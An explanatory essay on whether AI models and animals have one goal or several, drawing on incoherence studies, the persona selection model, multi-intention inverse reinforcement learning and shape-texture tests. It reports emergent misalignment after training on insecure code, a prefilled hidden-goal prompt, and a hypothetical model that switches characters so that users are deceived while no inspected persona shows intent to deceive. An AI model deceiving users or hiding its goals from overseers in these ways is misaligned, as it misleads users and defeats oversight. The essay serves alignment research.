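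Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0s for the rest, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). The Brier score, one of three error measures the researchers tried, adds up the squared differences from the correct answer. This gives an error of 0 for choosing A and 2 for choosing any other option.

| How often the model picks each option | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
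|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |
| A 70%, B, C and D 10% each | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so the squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. When the model in the middle row is wrong, it always gives the same wrong answer, yet its score is almost as high. The score depends mainly on whether the model gives the same answer each time.

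Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included general-knowledge and difficult science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its objectives. In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions or tasks where models reasoned longer or took more actions.

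The researchers divided attempts at the same science question or software repair into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were considerably more incoherent. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, which could otherwise explain the result, because hard questions take longer to think about and a struggling model may well give a different wrong answer each time.

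This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but a question may still have more answers that can be supported by a long argument than by a short one. In that case, the pattern would reflect the questions more than the models. The comparison also doesn't show that thinking for longer causes a model to become erratic. With a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

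The results on model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose, though the trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The paper's abstract stresses that larger models were more incoherent in several settings. Critics objected that in most comparisons between language models, size made no difference or reduced incoherence. In their revised summary, the researchers describe the relationship as inconsistent.

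### What error-incoherence leaves out

Critics also objected to the word "incoherence", which usually suggests that an agent's aims conflict or that it undermines its own efforts, because the measure has little to do with either. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001 would score 0.999, although it almost never goes wrong. A broken program that always printed the same wrong answer would score 0. Variation can also be the best way to pursue a single goal, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses.

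The researchers accepted part of this. They changed the name from "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" and clarified that the measure describes the make-up of errors, not their number. But they still held that the measure matters for safety. They argued that if a very capable model's remaining errors were mostly variance, the model would be unlikely to pursue the same unintended goal from one run to the next.

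That's a reasonable inference about goals that would show up as errors in the tests. It wouldn't cover a model that behaved well during testing and pursued another goal later. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that they need tasks with a known right answer, which limits what the method can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

We can't tell directly from either kind of error whether a model has a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a false belief about chemistry, not a desire to get the question wrong. And a model whose answers vary may still have a steady aim. Averaging several answers from o4-mini divided the variance by the number of answers but left the bias unchanged, so the noise had partly hidden a consistent tendency. Averaging four answers at a time would cut the variance in the last row of the table from 0.48 to 0.12.

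The measure also misses the kind of inconsistency that shard theorists care about, in which behaviour depends on context but isn't random. If a mouse always goes to the cheese in one maze and always to the corner in another, its behaviour has no variance in either maze.

Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. This AI has a goal but doesn't stick to it. The study is better evidence that models pursue goals unreliably than that they have no goals.

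### Goals that belong to a character

Language models are first trained to predict text, a stage called pre-training. Much of that text is about people who want things, so predicting it well requires some grasp of what they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had only been pre-trained continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model must have represented David's ambition, but that is no reason to conclude that the model itself wanted the job.

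Marks and colleagues call such characters personas. Developers turn the model into a product through post-training, in which they reward good replies in conversations between a user and an "Assistant". According to the persona selection model, post-training fills in the details of this one character, and the model keeps its ability to play characters. Users mostly interact with the Assistant. *The persona selection model*, a short summary from Anthropic, which develops Claude, compares the Assistant to Hamlet. We can discuss what Hamlet wants without believing that he is real or attributing his wishes to the paper he is printed on.

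The theory helps explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. When researchers trained a model to put security flaws into code, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues suggest that training changes the model's picture of who the Assistant is. Someone who sabotages code without being asked is more likely than most people to be malicious. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice, and the broader change doesn't appear.

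Studies of models' internals also support this view. In one model that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controlled the bad behaviour. This feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

Another example shows how easily a test could mistake a character's goal for the model's. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, a remark about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by saying that the goal was to make paperclips. Its post-training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but making them is the standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. The model seems to have supplied a goal that fit that kind of character.

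### Could the evidence have gone the other way?

A theory about characters can be suspiciously flexible, since there is nearly always some character who would do what the model did. One reader raised this objection in the discussion under the version of *the persona selection model* posted on the forum LessWrong. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the reader argued that if the training had left the model harmless, supporters of the theory could have said it had learned to play a well-meaning but poor programmer.

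One of the essay's authors answered that the training examples didn't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them gave every user full access to a file for no apparent reason. The theory also doesn't require most people who write insecure code to be malicious. If malice is merely more common among them than among other programmers, the training will still make malicious behaviour more frequent.

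The reader didn't accept this account of the code examples, but admitted that the bird names were harder to explain away. The reader mainly asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and that still seems right. Turner's prediction about where the mouse would go is a good example, because it was made before anyone had seen the results and could have been wrong.

### Goals outside the character

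If the theory covers everything an AI assistant does, knowing what the Assistant wants is enough to know what the system will pursue. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the theory covers everything, and they describe a range of possibilities.

At one extreme is the view that the model has no aims of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program. At the other is the view that the model is an alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and might one day stop. People who hold this second view often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask.

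A possibility between these extremes is that training adds a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, the model could learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The whole system would then work towards engagement even if none of the characters cared about it.

One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences also affect the text the model writes as the user. In the prompt, a user says a coin toss will decide which task the model gets. If it lands heads, the model gets a harmless probability problem, and if it lands tails, it must write a program to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to continue the *user's* text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

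The bias towards the preferred task appeared across 50 versions of the message, including ones in which tails led to that task. The model without post-training usually gave heads and tails about equal probability. So post-training had affected how the model predicted a coin toss in somebody else's message.

The result counts against the idea that the finished model is still a neutral predictor of text, but it doesn't show whose preference is responsible, because three different explanations all predict more heads. The model might have acquired the preference itself. The Assistant's traits might have spread to the other characters the model plays. Or the model might have learned to tell stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like.

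Other evidence makes a strong version of the shoggoth view look unlikely. When researchers give a post-trained model text that isn't formatted as a conversation, it usually continues the text much as it would have before post-training. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. An agent with its own agenda would presumably show more of it when the Assistant was absent, although a patient one might not.

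More reinforcement learning could give the model a goal of its own. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess at a superhuman level purely from rewards, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues say their theory seemed to remain as useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will last.

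*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that reasoning already relies on machinery that has little to do with character. A model can search for an answer by proposing one, writing "wait", proposing another and choosing the better one. The character affects which answers the model proposes and which it chooses. For example, a robot making coffee should reject a plan that involves kicking a baby out of the way. But reinforcement learning improves the search itself, and may take it far beyond anything the characters in the training text could do. This plausibly explains how a model's abilities could outgrow its character, but it doesn't show that the search has acquired a goal of its own.

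### From "which goal?" to "whose goal?"

If an AI assistant refuses to help with a dangerous request, that is evidence about what the Assistant wants. It is much weaker evidence about what the same model would do while playing a pirate, or while writing a program without playing any character. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test with a different character and with none. A goal that appears only with the Assistant probably belongs to the Assistant, while one that persists across the tests may belong to the model, though the coin toss shows that it could also be a trait that has spread from one character to the others.

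In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), instructing several models to act as human participants made little difference to how they chose which goals to work on, and the effects varied between models. Perhaps the models' way of choosing goals doesn't depend on the character they play, or perhaps a line in a prompt was too weak to create a new character.

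There is some evidence that the Assistant remains present even when a model plays someone else. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in the style of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, in character, whether it had written each summary. The characters least like the Assistant tended to claim summaries as their own when the text was more predictable to them than to the Assistant. When G. replaced the Assistant with other characters, none of them predicted these claims as consistently. The finding is a correlation and concerns authorship, not goals, but it suggests that a model's characters aren't fully separate.

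It also matters whether a character lasts long enough to have goals. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves "persona" for a stable profile that an observer could recognise again, and notes that many of the roles a model can play may not qualify. The Assistant is more likely to qualify than most, because post-training makes it the default. A pirate who appears for three sentences may want treasure in those sentences, but there's little point in asking what the pirate would do in a new situation.

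The distinction between character and model may blur. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader raised a scenario in which heavy training gradually gives an AI new goals, such as acquiring resources. One of the essay's authors asked whether these would be the Assistant's goals or the language model's. The reader said the Assistant's, but added that the two would become harder to tell apart as training turned the model into something other than a predictor of text.

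A system can work towards a result that none of its characters wants. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would truthfully say he didn't know, and Alice would never face the question. The user would be misled either way, but in the second case someone who examined Alice and Bob separately would find no intention to deceive in either of them. To study the difference, one reader of the essay proposed training a detector on the internal activity of a model whose Assistant lies, then checking whether it also activates when the model switches characters.

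## Whether several goals can always be rewritten as one

Some of the disagreement between these views may be only verbal. The mouse goes for the cheese when the cheese is near and for the corner otherwise. One observer can describe this as two goals and another as a single goal that depends on distance, and both will predict the same moves. If several goals can always be rewritten as one, asking how many goals an agent has may not be useful, because the answer would depend only on how the observer chooses to describe them.

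### Two ways to turn many goals into one

The most general rewriting works for almost any behaviour. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, takes a policy that always responds to the same history with the same action, where a history is everything that has happened so far. Shah then defines the utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

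The policy earns 1 at every step and any other policy earns less, so it maximises U. Even the agent that paid $9 to trade in a circle between A, B and C maximises a utility function of this kind, and its one goal is to have a history that contains those trades.

This is compatible with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, even though an agent with circular preferences breaks one of its axioms. Most of the axioms are about gambles, and Shah points out that when every action has a known result, they require only that preferences over outcomes be transitive. An observer can always meet this requirement by ranking the history the agent chose above the ones it didn't. Suppose someone picks an apple over a banana on Monday, a banana over a cherry on Tuesday, and a cherry over an apple on Wednesday. These choices are circular only if Monday's apple and Wednesday's apple count as the same thing.

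The other rewriting adds the context to the description of the outcome. If an agent scores outcomes with u₁ in context 1 and u₂ in context 2, a single function covers both:

U(c, x) = u_c(x),

where c is the context and x is the outcome. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, gives the example of a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No fixed ranking of the two cities fits both preferences. The problem goes away if "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" are separate states.

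Splitting states in this way is always possible, but the number of states grows quickly. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) note that a two-step history in a labyrinth with 127 places requires 127² = 16,129 states. A three-step history would require more than two million.

### Why an unrestricted goal predicts nothing

Suppose the mouse has gone to the cheese in 20 mazes, and in maze 21 it can again go to the cheese or the corner. A function of Shah's kind has a separate entry for each maze, so there are 2²¹ possible tables of choices, or about two million. The 20 observations eliminate all but two, and the mouse goes to the cheese in maze 21 in one and to the corner in the other, so an observer who allows every such table has learned nothing about maze 21.

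Shah wanted to block the inference that an intelligent agent must be goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021) also argues against Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where she uses "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

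One reason to expect such behaviour is that developers usually score agents on outcomes. An agent that trades in circles gets a poor score, so training is unlikely to produce a preference for circular histories. This is a good reason to set such strange functions aside, but it comes from how developers train agents, not from the coherence theorems.

The claim that an agent has one goal therefore needs some limit on what the goal can depend on. Brown and Young allow each of their maze agents one score per object. We can also predict behavior from a goal that depends on context, as long as there are few contexts. For example, if a mouse's goal is "cheese if it is within five steps, otherwise the corner", we can predict what it will do in a new maze.

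However, an observer who says the mouse has two goals and switches between them at five steps will make the same prediction. As long as each choice affects only the context in which the agent makes it, the number of goals is a matter of wording. But when a choice puts the goals in competition or links one context to another, what the agent does depends on how its goals combine.

### Four ways to combine two goals

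Let u₁(x) and u₂(x) be option x's scores on goals 1 and 2, and let the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. Two of the models below are mixture models, which treat behaviour as coming from several component policies, each with a weight.

- Weighted sum: the agent adds up the scores, U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x), and takes the option with the highest total.
- Fixed mixture: chance decides which goal guides each choice, so P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x). Here P₁(x) is the probability that an agent with only goal 1 would take x, and P₂(x) is the same for goal 2.
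- Context mixture: features of the situation, c, set the weights, so P(x | c) = w₁(c)P₁(x) + w₂(c)P₂(x).
- Committee: the agent has a default option d, and each goal can veto a change. It switches to x only if u₁(x) ≥ u₁(d) and u₂(x) ≥ u₂(d), with a gain on at least one goal.

The weighted sum is a unified goal in the full sense. The context mixture is close to what shard theorists have in mind.

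Suppose option A scores 10 on goal 1 and 0 on goal 2, written (10, 0), and option B scores (0, 10). Each weight is one half. In the context mixture, half of the situations activate only goal 1 and the other half activate only goal 2. In the committee, A and B are the default equally often.

All four agents then take A half the time and B half the time. The weighted-sum agent gives both options a total of 5 and picks one at random. The two mixture agents take A when goal 1 is active and B when goal 2 is. The committee agent keeps whichever option it has, because switching would lower one goal's score by ten points.

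Now add option C, which scores (7, 7). Its total is 7, so the weighted-sum agent always takes it. The mixture agents never do, because the active goal always has an option worth 10. The committee agent won't give up A for C, since goal 1's score would drop from 10 to 7, and it won't give up B for C, since goal 2's score would drop by the same amount.

An observer can also leave C out and make A slightly better. If A scores (11, 0), the weighted-sum agent is no longer indifferent and always chooses A. The other agents' choices don't change.

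| Model | Choice of A and B | Choice of A, B and C | Choice of B and an improved A | What decides between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Half each | Always C | Always A | Chance, because they tie |
| Fixed mixture | Half each | Half A, half B | Half each | Chance, which selects the goal |
| Context mixture | Half each | Half A, half B | Half each | The context |
| Committee | Half each | Keeps a default of A or B | Half each | The default |

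Researchers can distinguish the other three agents by repeating one choice with the same context and default. Only the fixed-mixture agent's choice will vary. If researchers then change the default and nothing else, only the committee agent will change its choice.

A refusal to compromise is weaker evidence of several goals than it appears from the table. If C scored only (4, 4), a weighted-sum agent would refuse it too, whatever its weights. A single goal also doesn't have to be a weighted sum. An agent that maximises u₁² + u₂² would refuse C because it scores A and B at 100 each and C at only 98. Improving A would distinguish this agent from a mixture agent. A would then score 121 and the single-goal agent would always take it, whereas the mixture agent would still take B half the time. But real agents make mistakes, and one that often errs might not respond reliably to so small an improvement.

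### Preferences that need a committee

Wentworth illustrates the committee with an agent that won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or vice versa. The agent prefers either one to plain cheese, and prefers a pizza with both toppings to all three. It has what Thornley calls a preferential gap between pepperoni and mushroom. Wentworth represents the agent as a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushroom, and both must agree to any change.

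*Why Subagents?* argues that this works for any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences don't run in a circle. The smallest number of members needed is called the preferences' "order dimension". It is 2 for the pizza preferences and 1 for a strict ranking from best to worst. This gives "how many goals?" a precise meaning that doesn't depend on how an observer words the goals. But an order dimension of 2 doesn't show that the agent contains two parts that want different things.

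Wentworth originally concluded that a committee was as good a model of an efficient agent as a single maximiser, but *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) withdraws that conclusion. In its main example, John and David share a pizza, and both must agree to any change of topping. John ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy. David ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

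They can do better by making a deal before any offers arrive. John agrees to let some changes from mushroom to anchovy go through, and David agrees to let some changes from anchovy to pepperoni go through. If they choose the probabilities of allowing each change well, they end up with anchovy as often as before, but with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both gain. Each such deal fills a gap in the committee's preferences, and when no more deals are worth making, the committee acts like a single maximiser.

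The same reasoning applies to A, B and C. Before the committee knows whether its default will be A or B, each member's expected score is 5. If they agree to switch to C whatever the default is, each gets 7. They have to agree before the default is known, because afterwards one of them would get 10 from it and have no reason to accept 7.

Wentworth argues that an agent with preferential gaps misses gains it could have had on average, so it has a reason to merge its goals even if nobody can exploit it. This differs from the money pump argument, which relies on sure losses that Thornley showed such an agent can avoid.

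*Why Not Subagents?* also lists several weaknesses in the argument. If the members disagree about which offers are likely, no deal may look good to both. In the example, they look ahead when they make the deal but not when they trade, which is odd unless a designer or a training process sets up the deal for them. The agent also needs some way to bind its later choices. The argument gives a reason for several goals to become one, but an agent that hasn't yet made the deals still behaves like a committee.

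### Planning across contexts

Suppose that only cheese counts for an agent in room 1, and only coins count in room 2. Written as one function, its goal is

U = cheese eaten in room 1 + λ × coins collected in room 2,

where λ is the value of a coin, measured in pieces of cheese. As long as nothing the agent does in one room affects the other, λ makes no difference to its behaviour.

Now suppose the agent can give up 1 piece of cheese in room 1 to get 5 coins in room 2. If λ is 1, an agent that maximises U gains 5 − 1 = 4 from the trade, so it accepts. An agent moved only by its current goal compares no cheese with one piece of cheese, so it refuses, and it would refuse even if offered 500 coins.

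The two agents differ in behaviour, not wording, even though they make the same choices within each room. Rewriting the two goals as one requires choosing a value for λ, which the agent may not have. A function over whole histories could still describe the refusal, but only because an observer can choose the function afterwards to match whatever the agent did.

A single refusal wouldn't settle the matter, because a maximiser of U also turns down 5 coins if λ is below 0.2. Researchers should therefore try increasingly large offers of coins. The agent might also be bad at planning. To check, researchers could offer it 5 pieces of cheese later in room 1 for 1 piece now. An agent that accepts this but refuses any number of coins can evidently plan for the goal it has now, but not for the one it will have next. Researchers would also have to make sure the agent knows that giving up cheese leads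 to coins.

### Inferring several goals from behaviour

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a single reward function to explain everything an agent does, while multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning infers several. Most multi-intention methods use some kind of mixture.

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, start from the case of a driver who is going safely to the shop one day and rushing to a meeting the next. The observer has records of many trips but doesn't know the purpose of any of them. The researchers choose the number of goals, K, in advance, and the program starts with K random reward functions. It then repeats two steps:

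1. For each trip, estimate the probability that it came from each goal. This is proportional to the goal's overall share of trips times the probability of the driver's actions under that goal.
2. Update each goal's share, and refit its reward function to all the trips, giving more weight to the trips that probably came from it.

Even small differences in the probability of each step can be enough to infer a trip's goal with confidence. For example, if two goals are equally common and each of a trip's ten steps has a probability of 0.8 under the first goal and 0.5 under the second, the first goal is 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, times as likely.

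This is a fixed mixture, with one goal for each trip. But Babeş-Vroman and colleagues use a weighted sum when a program has to act on what it has inferred. If the driver's goal is uncertain, the program adds up the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and maximises the total. If its data came from people who always took A or B, and it assigned equal probabilities to the next person wanting A or B, it would choose C, which none of those people ever chose. Choosing C is a sensible way to help someone whose goal is uncertain, but it would be a poor prediction of what that person will do.

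Later methods don't require researchers to fix the number of goals. Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, use a Dirichlet process, a statistical device that allows for a new group whenever the existing ones explain a case badly. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine the idea with neural networks. When their program considers one of M trips, the starting probability that it comes from a new goal is

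α / (M − 1 + α).

With 100 trips, this is 1% if α = 1 and about 9% if α = 10. The researchers set α, and their choice can affect how many goals they find.

These methods assume the goal stays the same for a whole trip, whereas switching models allow it to change along the way. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023), the probability of moving to another goal depends only on the current goal. Sheng and colleagues instead use a small neural network that takes the agent's whole history so far as input and gives each goal a weight at every step. This is a context mixture in which the context is the agent's own history.

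At each step, their method multiplies a goal's weight by the probability of the observed action under that goal. Suppose the network gives "get water" a weight of 0.7 and "go home" a weight of 0.3. The animal then makes a move that has a probability of 0.1 if it wants water and 0.8 if it wants to go home. The products are 0.07 and 0.24, which sum to 0.31, so the probability that the animal is going home is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%.

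### Mice in a labyrinth

Both groups tested their methods on recordings of ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth. The labyrinth had 127 places, one of which had a water port that gave a drink at most once every 90 seconds. Sheng and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 runs of 500 steps, fitted their model to some of the runs, and used it to predict the others. The score is the average log-likelihood, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column converts it into the typical probability that the model gave to the mouse's actual move. Guessing among the four possible moves would give 0.25.

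| Number of reward functions | Log-likelihood on new runs | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.87 | 0.42 |
| 2 | −0.76 | 0.47 |
| 3 | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | −0.59 | 0.56 |
| 5 | −0.55 | 0.58 |
| 6 | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Six reward functions gave the best predictions, but Sheng and colleagues chose three, which they labelled water, home and exploration. Adding more than three improved predictions less, the labyrinth had only two obvious things for a mouse to do (drink and go home), and an earlier study had also used three. With three, the model predicted better than that study's method, which scored −0.73.

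Zhu and colleagues settled on two goals for the thirsty mice, which they called "thirsty" and "tired". They chose the number using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit but penalises extra parameters. Analyses of the same experiment have yielded two, three or six goals, depending on the model and on how the researchers decided when to stop adding goals.

### Why components are not goals

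The labyrinth results are good evidence that one fixed map of rewards doesn't describe the mice well, but much weaker evidence about how many goals the mice had, because a component can stand for something other than a goal.

A component can stand for a strategy. Zhu and colleagues also studied mice that chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water at any time. Models with two and three components both fitted reasonably well, and the team chose three because these were easier to interpret biologically. In the "exploitation" state, a mouse stayed with a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. In the "disengaged" state, it chose at random after getting no water. In the "exploration" state, it tended to switch spouts whether or not it had just got water. The mice chose correctly 86%, 64% and 56% of the time in these three states. A mouse that wanted only water could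 show all three patterns if its attention wandered and it sometimes checked the other spout.

*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) defines a mode of behaviour to cover both the intention and, where relevant, the strategy. Its method groups runs by how similar their movements are, then looks for a reward function for each group. It doesn't need to know the number of groups beforehand. But two routes to the same place can end up in different groups, so the number of groups is not necessarily the number of goals.

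An extra component can also make up for something missing from the description of the situation. After a drink, a mouse in the labyrinth can't get another for 90 seconds, so even a mouse that cared only about water would have a reason to leave the port and come back. A reward function based only on location can't express "the port, if the last drink was long enough ago", so a model built from such functions may need a second one for the time in between. If researchers added the time since the last drink to the state description, one goal might be enough.

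With enough components, a model can start describing fragments of behaviour. Sheng and colleagues applied their method to recordings of robot arms under human control, and the fit kept improving, from −1.81 with two components to −0.82 with six. They reported four components: approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. With five or more, the extra components described brief adjustments of the gripper. Even the four are better described as stages of one task than as separate goals, since someone who wants to move a cup has to approach it, grasp it and carry it.

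These models also can't be used to test whether an agent plans across contexts, because they assume that it doesn't. Both switching models calculate the long-run value of each move as if a thirsty mouse would stay thirsty forever, and a mouse that wants to go home would always want to. Each component is therefore like the agent that refuses any number of coins. The single-goal model that they beat had one fixed reward function that didn't depend on context. Neither study compared the switching models with a model of a mouse that has one goal, knows it will get tired, and plans its drinking accordingly.

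The number of components can also be too low, because one reward function will fit two goals that lead to the same moves in every recorded run.

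## What a conflict test can and cannot show

A conflict test can separate two goals that lead to the same moves in every recording, but it is easy to mistake the goal that wins the test for the agent's goal. Image researchers have had the longest to find problems with such tests. Their cue-conflict images date from 2018, and recent studies disagree about what those images measured.

### Trouble with the shape share

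The shape share leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues point out that a network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape share, 80%, as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. The first network can barely use either cue. A network's shape share can also rise while it gets worse at recognising shapes, if its recognition of textures declines faster. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they reduced the numerical precision of several ResNets from 32 bits to 2. The networks' shape share on cue-conflict images rose, but their ordinary accuracy fell, and on a new set of images they got worse at recognising both shapes and textures.

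The result also depends on which answers the test permits. Suppose a network's first choice for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If "rabbit" isn't on the test's list of categories, the test records "cat". When convolutional networks could use any label, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%, on average. When they had to choose from the list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Calculated from those averages, the shape share rose from 16% to 40% when the answers were restricted.

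A fair conflict test also needs both cues to be recognisable. One of the original images shows a keyboard with an elephant's texture, and the keyboard is nearly impossible to make out. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name shapes and textures, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shapes and only 0.29 on textures. People's very high share of shape answers may therefore partly reflect how hard the textures were to name.

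Kim and colleagues made new images that isolate each cue as far as possible, and scored the two cues separately. The texture share of a standard ResNet-50 is 0.49 on these images, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Their test is a better measure of which cues a network can use, but it is less informative about which cue the network follows when an image contains both.

### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

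Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, stopped using conflict tests. They suspected that the original test had favoured its result, because style transfer had spread the texture over the whole picture, including the background, and people had answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines.

Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs, suppressed one kind of information at a time, and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. They suppressed texture by smoothing surfaces while keeping edges, and shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. Large tiles break up an object's overall outline, and small ones also break up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. ResNet-50 performed fairly well on everything except the small tiles, so they conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. People kept 76%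 of their accuracy with the small tiles. A ResNet-50 with a more modern training recipe kept 62%, so the weakness isn't built into the architecture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that a large drop in accuracy has two possible causes. The network may rely heavily on the cue, or the alteration may have destroyed more of the information that distinguishes one category from another. To compare alterations fairly, they measure that damage with a fixed set of hand-designed image features:

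damage = 1 − (separation in altered images / separation in originals),

where separation is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. If it falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. They then compared blurring, which suppresses texture, with warping, which suppresses shape. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blurring, which suggests that they rely more on texture.

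Matching the damage is a clear improvement, but Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, because shuffling creates false edges and mixes objects with their backgrounds. In their preliminary comparison, before any matching, four of the five networks already did worse under blurring. The table shows the unmatched results for ResNet-50.

| Researchers | Cue suppressed | Method | Accuracy kept |
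|---|---|---|---|
| Burgert and colleagues | Texture | Smoothing that keeps edges | 80% |
| Burgert and colleagues | Overall shape | Shuffling large tiles | 83% |
| Burgert and colleagues | Local shape | Shuffling small tiles | 28% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Texture | Blurring | 64% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Shape | Warping | 72% |

So the ranking of shape and texture depends on how researchers remove each one. It also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues trained the same architecture on other types of image and found that it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images. There may be no general answer to whether this kind of network relies on shape or texture.

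### Winning a conflict and mattering in practice

Jiang and colleagues distinguish *cue preference*, which is the cue a network follows when two cues disagree, from *feature reliance*, which is how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. A network can have a texture preference and still need shape for most of the ordinary images it recognizes correctly.

Suppose a mouse trained with cheese near the top-right corner goes for the cheese in 90% of the mazes where the two are far apart. Researchers then return to ordinary mazes and make the cheese invisible. If the mouse still reaches the cheese's square 80% of the time, because heading for the corner usually takes it there, its success in ordinary mazes depends little on seeing the cheese. The 90% result helps predict what the mouse will do when the cheese is far from the corner, while the 80% result helps explain why it does well in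 ordinary mazes.

Removal tests for agents have the same problem of unequal damage. Hiding the cheese changes one square, while removing the corner means redesigning the maze. One possible baseline is a planning program given only the remaining information. If hiding the cheese lowers the planner's performance far more than removing the corner does, a larger drop in the mouse's performance when the cheese is hidden doesn't indicate a stronger desire for cheese.

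A win also doesn't show that the losing goal is absent. A mouse that values cheese at 10 and a dish at 9 will choose the cheese every time when both are equally close, just like a mouse that doesn't care about dishes. The two mice behave differently only when the cheese is gone. The rats that repeated a turn on Day 16 still remembered the place, and Jiang and colleagues note that networks may still encode shape in their intermediate layers even when their answer depends on texture.

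### When one goal is easier to pursue

The agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials seemed to favour colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) examines what the agent could see. The game shrinks each picture to 64 × 64 pixels before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the gem disappear only about 20% of the time but the line about half the time, so the agent often couldn't see the line to choose it.

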